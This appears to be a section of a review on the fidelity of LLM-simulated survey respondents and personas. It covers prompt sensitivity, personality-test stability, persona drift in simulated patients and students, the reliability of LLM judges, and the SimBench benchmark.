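In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) restate this result and present a free software package that automates such changes. They also tabulate how often a model's 25 answers to a question had exactly the same distribution before and after a change. Reversing the options left 69% of Gemini-1.5-Pro's distributions unchanged, 50% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Paraphrasing the question left 55%, 66% and 16% unchanged, so Gemini-1.5-Pro was more sensitive to rewording than to reordering. The small model's distributions changed much more often than the large models' did, but one different answer in 25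 counts as a change, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models vary more even when the prompt stays the same.

These experiments on option order used no personas, but the order may also matter when a model plays a person, and it could then change a study's conclusion. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) includes a small check in which three models played older and younger people. In one model, reversing the options moved the difference in loneliness between the age groups from +0.5 to −1.667, which changed which group appeared lonelier. The difference kept its sign in the other two models. These figures are very rough because each combination had only six answers. But a researcher who showed every simulated respondent the options in the same order would not have seen this effect.

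One way to remove order bias is to randomise the order of the options and average the results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, did this for 43 models, using questions from the American Community Survey. With the bias removed, models of all sizes showed little preference for any option, and their averaged answers tended towards an even split. Such models also appear to represent whichever group's real answers are closest to an even split. The steadier answers of Gemini-1.5-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B suggest that this is less true of later models.

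### Changing how the prompt presents the persona

Guerra-Solano and Li tested 41 personas, such as a biologist, a lawyer and a religious person, in 48 settings. The settings combined four ways of describing the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three temperatures. The questions have correct answers, so the study measures how well a model answers in character, not which opinions it expresses.

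Average accuracy missed much of the instability, because a persona could score about the same in two settings while getting different questions right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the steadiest of the five models on individual questions, a persona's accuracy differed by an average of only 1.6 percentage points between two settings. Yet of the questions a persona got right in at least one setting, it got 53% wrong in at least one other. This measure is strict, since one wrong answer in 48 settings is enough for a question to count.

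The question format caused more instability than the temperature did. The best and worst personas also changed with the settings, so a finding that a model performs better with one persona than another may depend on the prompt format.

### Repeating personality tests

People's scores on a good personality questionnaire are fairly stable over several weeks, as Lin notes. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) measured how stable models' answers are. They gave 29 models two questionnaires with a total of 71 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. In the main experiment, a model rated the statements one after another in a single conversation at temperature 0. The researchers repeated this with the statements in 250 random orders and computed the standard deviation of the answers to each statement.

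Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had standard deviations above 0.3. A standard deviation of 0.3 is modest, equivalent to a model answering 4 to a statement in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other. Tosato and colleagues did not retest people in the same way, so their suggestion that models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour goes beyond the evidence.

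They also tried three things that might have steadied the answers:

- **Reasoning.** Variation generally increased when models reasoned before answering. Tosato and colleagues attribute this to the models producing different justifications in different runs. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, and a longer text gives random draws more chances to diverge, so the effect might be smaller at temperature 0.
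- **A detailed persona.** Results varied with the character. Playing a Buddhist monk reduced variation, while playing a person with schizophrenia increased it.
- **Conversation history.** Keeping earlier questions and answers in view increased variation in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar split by size. They gave seven models a 120-statement personality test in three versions and measured the share of statements that received the same score every time. With paraphrased statements, conversation history raised this share from 47% to 73% for Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 55% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. With reordered options, history raised it from 45% to 91% for GPT-4-Turbo.

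Part of that gain may come from the model imitating its own earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues tested this by changing every previous answer in the history to the neutral option. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B then chose the neutral option every time. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 of the 120 statements, up from two or three, so the history affected only some of their answers.

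Sandhan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. Conversation history raised agreement between runs from 35% to 48%, but it reduced the average error against the human ratings only from 6.67 to 6.42. Random answers had an average error of 8.21.

Some researchers have found good stability without conversation history. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests of models, describes an experiment in which Jen-tse Huang and colleagues varied the instructions, statements, language, labels and order in 2,500 combinations. Sandhan and colleagues describe the experiment's result as largely robust. The survey also cites work in which GPT-3.5 approached human stability on personality traits. The disagreement may come partly from the level of measurement, since an average over many statements can stay stable while individual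 answers change.

Even very stable scores can be wrong. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients described in published cases and filled in a standard questionnaire on eating disorders. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the score was identical in all 50 runs. But the simulated patients' scores were higher than the published values, an error that repetition and rewording alone could not have revealed.

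Consistent answers to a questionnaire may not reflect a stable simulated trait. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that models recognise what a statement measures and answer accordingly. They rewrote one personality questionnaire to make its traits less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking after others run out of things to say. Across eight models, the traits explained 49% of the variation in answers to the original questionnaire and 24% in answers to the rewritten one.

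Song and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to prewritten replies to everyday requests. People had linked these replies to particular traits. The results did not show the consistency seen in the questionnaires. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers in roughly the direction that real groups differ, but did not shift the reply probabilities that way. Prewritten replies are not free conversation, but these results are a reason not to assume that a persona that scores as agreeable will also talk agreeably.

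### People react to wording too

People's answers also change with how a question is presented. Rupprecht and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. All nine models they tested favoured late options, even though the questions were written. They also note that typing errors and small changes of phrasing affect models' answers but usually don't change people's.

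Most direct comparisons find people more consistent than models. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had models play fictional characters and real-world personas, then measured the values they expressed after conversations on different topics. For every model, the ranking of the characters on each value was less stable than the ranking among people, even though the comparison favoured the models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that models' personality scores were not as stable as people's when the researchers repeated or rephrased the test.

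The order of the questions is a partial exception. Sandhan and colleagues cite a human study in which question order made little difference. It also made little difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, but Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were sensitive to it.

People's answers can also change with wording, so a simulation that never reacted to wording would be unrealistic. To judge whether a model reacts too strongly to reversed answer options, a researcher would have to give both versions of the survey to people as well.

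### Checking whether simulated opinions add up

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, AAAI 2026) proposes a quality check that a team can run before paying for a large human survey. The first part of the check varies whose opinion the model is asked to give and tests whether the answers are consistent with one another.

Suppose a model rates how harmful a claim is to a particular group, on a scale from 1 to 6. Playing men, it gives an average of 2, and playing women, an average of 4. If it then gives 5 for the average person, the three answers cannot describe one population of men and women. In symbols, there should be a share of men *q*, between 0 and 1, such that

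average rating = q × (men's rating) + (1 − q) × (women's rating).

Here 5 = 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = −0.5, an impossible share. The weak version of the test requires a possible *q* for most claims on a topic, and the strong version requires the same *q* for all of them. Suppose the men's, women's and average ratings are 2, 4 and 3 for one claim, which gives *q* = 0.5, and 3, 5 and 4.8 for another, which gives *q* = 0.1. Both values are possible, so the claims pass the weak test, but they fail the strong one because the share of men in the population should be the same for both claims.

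Neumann and colleagues applied the tests to claims about four divisive topics, such as abortion and illegal immigration. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed the weak test when it required a possible *q* for 80% of the claims. In 19 of the 96, a single fixed *q* was plausible across the whole topic.

Noise alone can make a model fail the weak test, so these failures do not always mean that the model is illogical. If a model simulates no difference between men and women, all three ratings estimate the same number, and the average person's rating falls in the middle by chance only about one time in three.

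The second part of the check can detect that situation because it tests whether the simulated groups differ where experts expect them to. Men and women should agree about harmless statements such as "A circle is round" and differ about claims on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap of 3.42 points on abortion but also one of 0.45 on the harmless statements. GPT-4 produced almost no gap on either. When Neumann and colleagues compared the models with about 1,600 human ratings, the newer models, including GPT-5-mini, understated the gender gap on most of the divisive topics.

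Neumann and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims. The tuned model met every expectation about group differences and matched the human gaps on all topics tested. But its pass rate on the weak test of logic fell from 44% with prompting alone to 19%.

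## Watching simulated people over a whole conversation

When a language model plays a depressed patient, the patient may become cheerful and full of plans a few replies after the therapist offers some sympathy and a suggestion. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, report that simulated patients tend to be "cured" in this way, but don't count how often it happens. A trainee who practises on such a patient may come to believe that one kind remark is enough to cure depression.

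The patient's first reply may be in character, so asking a single question in ten wordings would not reveal the problem. In a conversation, the model responds to a growing text that includes its own earlier replies and everything the other speaker has said, and any of this can pull it away from the persona.

### Three scores for a conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues had one model play the simulated person and another play a therapist, teacher or chat partner. A third model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the simulated person's replies. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds reply *y* consistent with *x*, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the persona and r₁, …, r_T are the replies.

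Prompt-to-line consistency measures persona consistency. It is the share of replies that fit the persona, and the judge reads each reply without the rest of the conversation:

C(prompt) = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency measures internal consistency. It is the share of replies, from the second onwards, that contradict nothing the speaker said earlier. The judge reads the conversation but not the persona:

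C(line) = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), with *i* running over all replies before *t*

Because of the minimum, a reply scores 0 if it clashes with even one earlier reply.

For question-and-answer consistency, the judge model first writes *K* = 5 multiple-choice questions about the persona. The simulated person answers all five at each point in the conversation, and the score is the share of answers that match the correct ones:

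C(Q&A) = (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ [answer *k* after reply *t* is correct]

The bracket equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The prompt for this step includes the persona again, so a model can look up the correct answer there.

Suppose the persona is a 41-year-old woman who has been depressed since she lost her job. She sleeps badly, avoids her friends and doubts that anything will help. After her second reply, the therapist suggests that she take a walk each morning.

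| Patient's reply | Fits the persona | Contradicts no earlier reply | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I was awake until four again." | 1 | n/a | 5 of 5 |
| 2. "Jo rang, but I didn't pick up." | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| 3. "A walk is a great idea. I feel hopeful already!" | 0 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| 4. "Mornings are fine, I never have trouble sleeping." | 0 | 0 | 4 of 5 |

Her prompt-to-line score is 2/4 = 0.50, her line-to-line score is 2/3 = 0.67, and her question-and-answer score is 18/20 = 0.90. The third reply passes the line-to-line check because someone who slept badly can still feel hopeful. If the fourth reply had been just as cheerful but had not mentioned sleep, the line-to-line score would have been 1 and the prompt-to-line score would still have been 0.50.

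### Chat, teaching and counselling

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small open models in conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns, counting both speakers' turns. The models simulated chat partners with detailed life stories, students with a preferred way of learning, and patients with a problem such as grief or anxiety.

| Role | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
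| Student | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Student | Gemma-2-2B | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Student | Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Patient | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Patient | Gemma-2-2B | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Patient | Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Chat partner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Chat partner | Gemma-2-2B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Chat partner | Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

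Line-to-line scores were at least 0.90 in seven of the nine rows. Abdulhai and colleagues call them "uniformly high", but Llama's simulated patients scored 0.68. Prompt-to-line scores were lower in most rows and fell to 0.51 for Gemma's students.

Larger models did much better in two of the roles. In a sample of 30 conversations, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had prompt-to-line scores between 0.95 and 0.99 as students and chat partners, but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings leaves models too cheerful to play someone with depression.

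The effect of conversation length also depended on the role. For Llama-3.1-8B, the patients' prompt-to-line score fell from 0.74 in 10-turn conversations to 0.57 in 60-turn ones. The students' score barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.83, and the chat partners' score rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Each figure is an average over the whole conversation, so the patients' late replies must have scored below 0.57. If the first 10 turns of a long conversation scored the same as a 10-turn conversation, the other 50 averaged about 0.54.

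### How a lost persona can stay coherent

Line-to-line scores can be high even when the model isn't following its assigned persona, because its replies can still agree with one another. In one of the published chats, the model was supposed to play Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In his first reply, Ethan said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. He then described a cliff rescue and his years with the rescue charity, which fit his first reply but not the assigned persona.

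Repetition has a similar effect, because a speaker who keeps saying the same thing can't contradict herself. In another chat, a model playing Deborah, a lifelong resident of West Virginia, copied her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth, Minnesota, and then repeated it almost unchanged.

For Llama and Mistral, line-to-line scores even rose as conversations grew longer. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this is because replies that no longer fit the persona generally agree with each other. That can't be the full explanation, since under their formula one clash with an early, in-character reply is enough for a score of 0. A longer conversation offers more chances of a clash, so the score should fall. It probably doesn't because the judge is instructed to report only clear conflicts, and a change of mood is seldom one. The judge may also miss a conflict with something said 40 turns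 earlier.

### Does the judge agree with people?

All three scores depend on the judge. To check it, Abdulhai and colleagues had thirty people rate how consistent the replies in 75 excerpts were on a scale of 1 to 6, and counted a rating of 4 or more as "consistent". In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with the human raters about 80% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The text gives 77% and 69%, with no explanation for the difference.

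A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other simply because the people rate carelessly. Suppose each person reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A model that is always right would agree with each of them 80% of the time.

Raw agreement can also be high because nearly everything passes. Kappa corrects for this:

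κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The tables give an average κ of 0.55 between the judge and people and 0.30 among people, while the text gives 0.40 and 0.06. Even 0.30 is low, so the human judgments used to check the judge were themselves inconsistent.

Agreement with people varied widely around the averages. It was 94% for line-to-line consistency in chat but 50% for question-and-answer consistency in chat, no better than a coin toss. The κ reported beside that 50% is 0.504, but κ cannot exceed the raw agreement it corrects, so the two numbers must come from different calculations.

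Some of the published verdicts are plainly wrong. One student persona likes to connect history, art and science. According to the judge's explanations, all five of the student's replies fit this description, but three of the explanations end in "YES", the code for a contradiction, so the conversation scored 0.4 instead of 1. In another case, a patient with imposter syndrome said it felt as if one wrong move would bring everything crashing down. The judge found this out of character, although fear of exposure is close to the definition of the condition. Errors like these may account for part of the low prompt-to-line scores, but the published figures don't show how much.

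Later studies with newer judges give mixed results, depending largely on what the judge has to assess. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares a judge with one of the paper's authors on several tasks, and agreement (κ) ranged from 0.12 to 0.96. The lowest value came from a task in which several responses were often equally acceptable.

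An LLM judge that almost never calls a tie will also report differences between simulators that people can't see. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two LLM judges picked which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying. People agreed with the judges in 59% of ratings and with each other in 47%. But people called a tie in 22% of ratings, while one judge called a tie in 7.4% of pairs and the other in 0.6%.

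For simulated therapy clients, the choice of judge can change which simulator looks best. *PatientAct* (2026) presents a client simulator designed to resist the therapist more realistically, and its largest gain in human ratings was in the quality of that resistance. A GPT-5.4 judge given the same guidelines ranked the simulators differently. It scored a rival simulator highly on resistance, possibly because the rival follows explicit rules about how receptive the client is, and a model can more easily recognise rule-based resistance.

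*PersonaEval* (2025) reports a more basic weakness in model judges, which often can't tell from a dialogue who is speaking. The best models then available identified the speaker correctly in about 69% of cases, compared with 90.8% for people. Current models may do better, but a judge that can't identify the speaker is unlikely to grade the portrayal well.

### Persona drift in newer models

Researchers knew about persona drift before these scores existed. Kenneth Li and colleagues found it in 2024 within eight rounds of conversation with LLaMA-2-70B, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Two studies from 2026 show that it persists in much stronger models.

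In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, play students with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each student told a friend about the school day over nine exchanges. After every third exchange, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the questions did not appear in the original. Three LLM raters, who did not know which persona the model was playing, also scored the last three exchanges on the observer's version of the questionnaire.

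For the students with strong symptoms, the observer score fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale, while the self-report changed by 0.1. The model still described the persona correctly when asked directly, but what the student said reflected it less and less. Question-and-answer consistency is also a form of self-report, so it may miss drift that a teacher talking to the student would notice.

The observer score fell by only 0.1 in a scripted version, where the student answered fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework. This supports a suggestion by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues that part of the measured drift may be a change of subject. A rater can score only the symptoms that come up, and a free conversation may move away from situations in which a student would mention losing focus. A real student with ADHD wouldn't mention symptoms in every reply either, and the study has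 no human conversations for comparison.

Five psychologists checked the LLM raters in this study by scoring 20 single accounts of a working day written by the models. Their scores matched the raters' closely, with an agreement coefficient of 0.95 out of 1. No psychologist checked the raters on segments of free conversation, where the drift appeared. On those segments, the LLM raters also agreed less with one another (0.72, against 0.92 for accounts of a school day).

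*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) ran longer conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. With no intervention, the observer score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale. The paper lists several possible causes but doesn't test them. The persona makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes, so it may have less influence on each reply. The model's trained preference for agreeable answers may also make a student who is meant to be distracted and impulsive more attentive.

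They then tried to slow the drift by inserting messages that only the simulated student received:

- A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona slowed the decline by 22% to 27%.
- Repeating the whole persona slowed it by 35% to 38%.
- Instructions from a monitoring model, which compared recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and named the symptoms to show more or less of, slowed it by 87%.

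Sending the first two kinds of message only when drift appeared worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule. The result for the monitoring model deserves less weight because the monitor used the same questionnaire items that the raters used to measure success. The student may have learned to display those items without being portrayed more faithfully in other ways. The monitor's target was also based on the student's behaviour in the first four turns, so any mistake in those turns would persist. Abdulhai and colleagues went beyond prompting by training a model with prompt-to-line consistency as its reward.

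### Comparing what agents report with how they talk

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tests for a gap between how simulated people, or agents, describe themselves and how they behave. Its method, Latent Profiling, uses a short survey to predict how an agent should behave in a later conversation. TrustSim's paired questions had a similar aim, but Latent Profiling's second measurement is a discussion with another agent.

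The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a topic. There are nine, from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to "Immigration is a benefit to our country", with three at each of three levels of contentiousness.
2. Create the agents. Combining age, gender, region, type of area and education gives 960 descriptions. Each comes in five versions, one neutral and four with a mild or strong push for or against the topic, which makes 4,800 agents per topic.
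3. Survey each agent alone. It rates its agreement with the topic statement from 1 to 5, which is its preference, and answers nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others sway it, which give its openness. Together these form the latent profile.
4. Pair the agents so that many combinations of preference, openness and push meet. One asks the other about the topic, and each speaks up to five times.
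5. Score the agreement. A Qwen3-32B judge reads at most the last three statements from each agent and rates how far they agree, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5. The analysis uses the final rating.

Mooney and colleagues took six expectations from research on human attitudes and persuasion. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-12B, the model they examined most closely, and the number of models that passed each test.

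| Expectation | Result for Gemma-3-12B | Models passing, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The further apart two agents' preferences, the less they agree | Agreement falls from 3.76 to 1.90 | 5 |
| 2. Telling both agents to hold a firm stance raises agreement between allies and lowers it between opponents | Rises by 0.48 for allies, but also by 0.20 for opponents | 1 |
| 3. A shared dislike unites a pair as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for a shared dislike, 4.8 for a shared liking | 0 |
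| 4. For pairs with identical preferences, the topic's contentiousness makes no difference | Differences of up to 0.71 | 0 |
| 5. More open pairs agree more | They do | 7 |
| 6. Among opponents, the least open pairs agree least | They agree most | 1 |

The first and fifth tests look for an overall correlation, and most models passed them. The other four examine particular kinds of pair. The second, for example, is based on social judgment theory, which predicts that people with firm views see nearby positions as closer than they are and distant ones as further away. Two opponents who have both received firm instructions should therefore agree less than other opponents do, but with Gemma they agreed slightly more. Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents look human in aggregate but do not behave as their own profiles predict.

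The conclusion may be right, but some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In one published example of a shared dislike, both agents preferred autumn to spring. One said that "Fall's the best" and the other that spring was muddy and full of sneezes, yet the judge rated their agreement 2 out of 5. Two agents who both opposed immigration received a 1. The judge seems to have scored whether the agents agreed with the statement rather than with each other. Two agents who preferred mountains also rejected their statement ("Beaches are better than mountains") but received a 5, perhaps because they praised mountains without expressing disagreement. Mooney and colleagues report no check of this judge against human raters, so the judge's errors may explain part of the gap between 2.6 and 4.8. The fourth test has the same problem, because the topic mattered most for pairs with a shared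 dislike.

The openness score also counts two answers in the wrong direction. The score is the number of "yes" answers to nine questions, and a higher score is supposed to mean that an agent is easier to persuade. But two of the questions ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with people and whether it stands firm under strong opposition. A "yes" to either suggests that the agent is harder to persuade, yet it raises the score. Some agents in the "least open" pairs may therefore have said they dislike disagreeing, which would help explain why those pairs agreed most.

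The fourth test is also hard to pass because a model fails if there is any statistically detectable difference between topics, and running more conversations makes smaller differences detectable.

The result for firm-stance instructions is more reliable because neither the confusion over shared dislikes nor the openness score affects it. However, a shift of 0.20 is small on a five-point scale.

All nine models were open and had at most 12 billion parameters. Mooney and colleagues stress that the failures occur across model sizes, but the largest model in each family passed two or three tests, while the smallest passed at most one. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the far larger models of late 2026 would perform.

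### Real people in the same tests

No people took part in the Latent Profiling experiments. The expectations come from theories that researchers developed in other settings, and real people might fail some of the tests too. Two strangers with opposite views on taxes may well stay polite for five turns each, whatever they said in a survey beforehand. To show that the agents' incoherence differs from people's, researchers would have to survey human participants, pair them in the same way and score their conversations with the same judge.

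Abdulhai and colleagues used people only to rate the models' replies. They did not score any conversations between real patients and therapists, so nobody knows what prompt-to-line score a real patient would get. It would presumably be below 1, because patients contradict themselves and some improve. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of this kind.

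In studies that compare simulated clients with people, the simulated clients seem too easy to talk to. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) reports that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing the same kind of role. As a result, the counsellors spent more effort on reflecting facts back to the client and less on helping the client to open up. The human role-players may themselves be more orderly than real clients. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts criticised a simulated client in distress as too agreeable and too grammatically polished, which gave trainees little practice in handling resistance.

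*The Average Patient* (2026) compares the questionnaire answers of patients simulated by 17 models with those of real people who had the same total score. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, real respondents with totals of 15 to 24 out of 27 answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the items, because few people have every symptom. The simulated patients did so for at most 4.5%. Two real respondents also differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two patients simulated by the same model.

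The same thing happened in simulated clinical interviews. When the persona included only the severity of the depression, raters found nearly every symptom in every patient. An AI interviewer talking to these patients therefore never had to recognise that a symptom was absent, and it placed only a quarter of them in the severity band given in their persona. In another version, each simulated patient received a real respondent's symptom profile and only had to put it into words. The interviewer then placed about half of the patients correctly, and half to two thirds of the missing variation returned.

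## Comparing simulated answers with survey data: the SimBench benchmark

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests fidelity by putting 20 existing datasets of human answers into one format and measuring how closely 45 language models can predict them. Hu and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### From individual answers to response distributions

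The datasets cover opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, general-knowledge quizzes and ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues looked for datasets with many participants, licences that permit reuse, and self-contained multiple-choice questions available in English. The participants come from more than 130 countries, but only eight of the datasets have representative samples. Many of the other datasets come from website volunteers or paid online workers.

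For each question, Hu and colleagues use the share of people who chose each option. In Afrobarometer, a survey of 39 African countries, one question is whether the respondent's country will be more democratic in five years. The answers of all respondents form one response distribution, and the answers of city dwellers, or of people with a given level of education, form others. Pairing every question with every such group gives 10,930,271 distributions. That is far too many to run, so Hu and colleagues drew two smaller sets:

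- SimBenchPop, with 7,167 test cases, takes up to 500 from each of the 20 datasets and uses the answers of everyone who took part. The prompt describes these people only briefly, for example as American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.
- SimBenchGrouped, with 6,343 test cases, uses five large surveys and covers people who share one characteristic, such as an age bracket or a religion. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which such groups differ widely.

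### Forecasting a poll or answering it

For a base model, the question ends where the letter of the answer belongs, and Hu and colleagues use the probability the model assigns to each letter as the predicted share for that option. For an instruction-tuned model, they write a prompt that describes the model as "a group of individuals" and have it estimate how many of them would choose each option, in percentages such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B. They tried both methods on several instruction-tuned models, and the stated percentages always scored much better than the letter probabilities.

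An instruction-tuned model's score therefore measures how well it forecasts a poll. In a silicon sample, the model answers as one person after another and the researcher counts the replies. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares these two tasks, which it calls estimation and emulation, using 59 survey questions about the economy and three pairs of models, each a base model and its tuned version. In the emulation task, the models gave interview answers in their own words, and an LLM judge sorted these into the four answer options. The table gives the average TVD from the human answers. A uniform guess, which gives every option 25%, had a TVD of 0.271.

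| Model | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The tuned 32B model was the best of the six at estimating the percentages, but its error more than doubled when it answered as individual respondents. All three tuned models did much worse than a uniform guess when answering this way, partly because their replies were so alike. The base models did better, but by this measure they only roughly matched a uniform guess. A high SimBench score is thus evidence that an instruction-tuned model can estimate roughly how people answer, but its simulated respondents may still give answers quite different from those estimates.

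### How the score works

The score compares a model's error with that of a uniform guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U is the uniform distribution. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than a uniform guess scores 0. Suppose again that 70% of the town's residents oppose the charge on cars and 30% favour it. The uniform guess is 50/50, so TVD(P, U) is 0.20.

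| Forecast (oppose/favour) | TVD from human answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.10 | 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.20) = 50 |
| 90/10 | 0.20 | 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.20) = 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.25 | 100 × (1 − 0.25/0.20) = −25 |

The formula fails when people split evenly, because it divides by TVD(P, U), which is then zero. When the split is nearly even, a small error can produce a very low score. If people split 51/49 and the model predicts 55/45, its error is 0.04, but its score is 100 × (1 − 0.04/0.01), or −300. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues divide each error by the average TVD(P, U) of all test cases from the same dataset. If that average were 0.20, the 55/45 prediction would score 80. As a result, a uniform guess scores zero only on average over a dataset. On a single question it can score 100, if people split evenly, or far below zero, if they nearly all agree.

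The best model's score of about 40 doesn't imply that its predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to the human answers, although Hu and colleagues write that they are. When people split 70/30, a forecast of 82/18 scores 40, but its TVD is 0.12 from the human answers and 0.32 from the uniform distribution.

A score of 100 is also unattainable on some datasets because few people answered each question. The gambling questions average 17 answers each. If 70% of a large population would choose gamble A, the share in a sample of 17 people would differ from 70% by about 9 percentage points on average. On a dataset of such questions, a forecast of 70/30 would score only about 57.

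### Results for 45 models

| Model | Type | Average TVD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Instruction-tuned | 0.191 | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 0.209 | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Instruction-tuned | 0.211 | 34.52 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Instruction-tuned | 0.231 | 28.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.263 | 16.56 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Base | 0.283 | 15.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Base | 0.283 | 13.34 |
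| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.317 | −0.15 |
| Uniform guess | n/a | 0.348 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.404 | −21.36 |

Claude-3.7-Sonnet did best. About 19 of every 100 answers it predicted would have to change to match the human distribution, compared with 35 for a uniform guess. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, including ten below zero. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly below zero even though its average TVD was lower than a uniform guess's. This can happen because errors count for more in datasets where a uniform guess is already close to the human answers.

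Larger models generally scored higher. The three instruction-tuned Llama models gained about 16 to 18 points for each tenfold increase in size. But Gemma-3-27B did no better than Gemma-3-12B, and the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.21, while the 8B base version scored 4.12. Hu and colleagues compressed the 70B base models more heavily to fit them into memory, which may partly explain the 70B model's lower score.

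Longer reasoning made little difference to SimBench scores. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, while o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. Telling models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes the predicted answers too rational, because people often rely on rules of thumb.

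### Surveys, gambles and jokes

Models did best on opinion surveys. The top scores were about 60 on OpinionQA, a set of questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Scores were lower for choices between gambles and for the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. They were lowest for ratings of how funny jokes are, belief in conspiracy theories, and a questionnaire on Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others). On these, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess.

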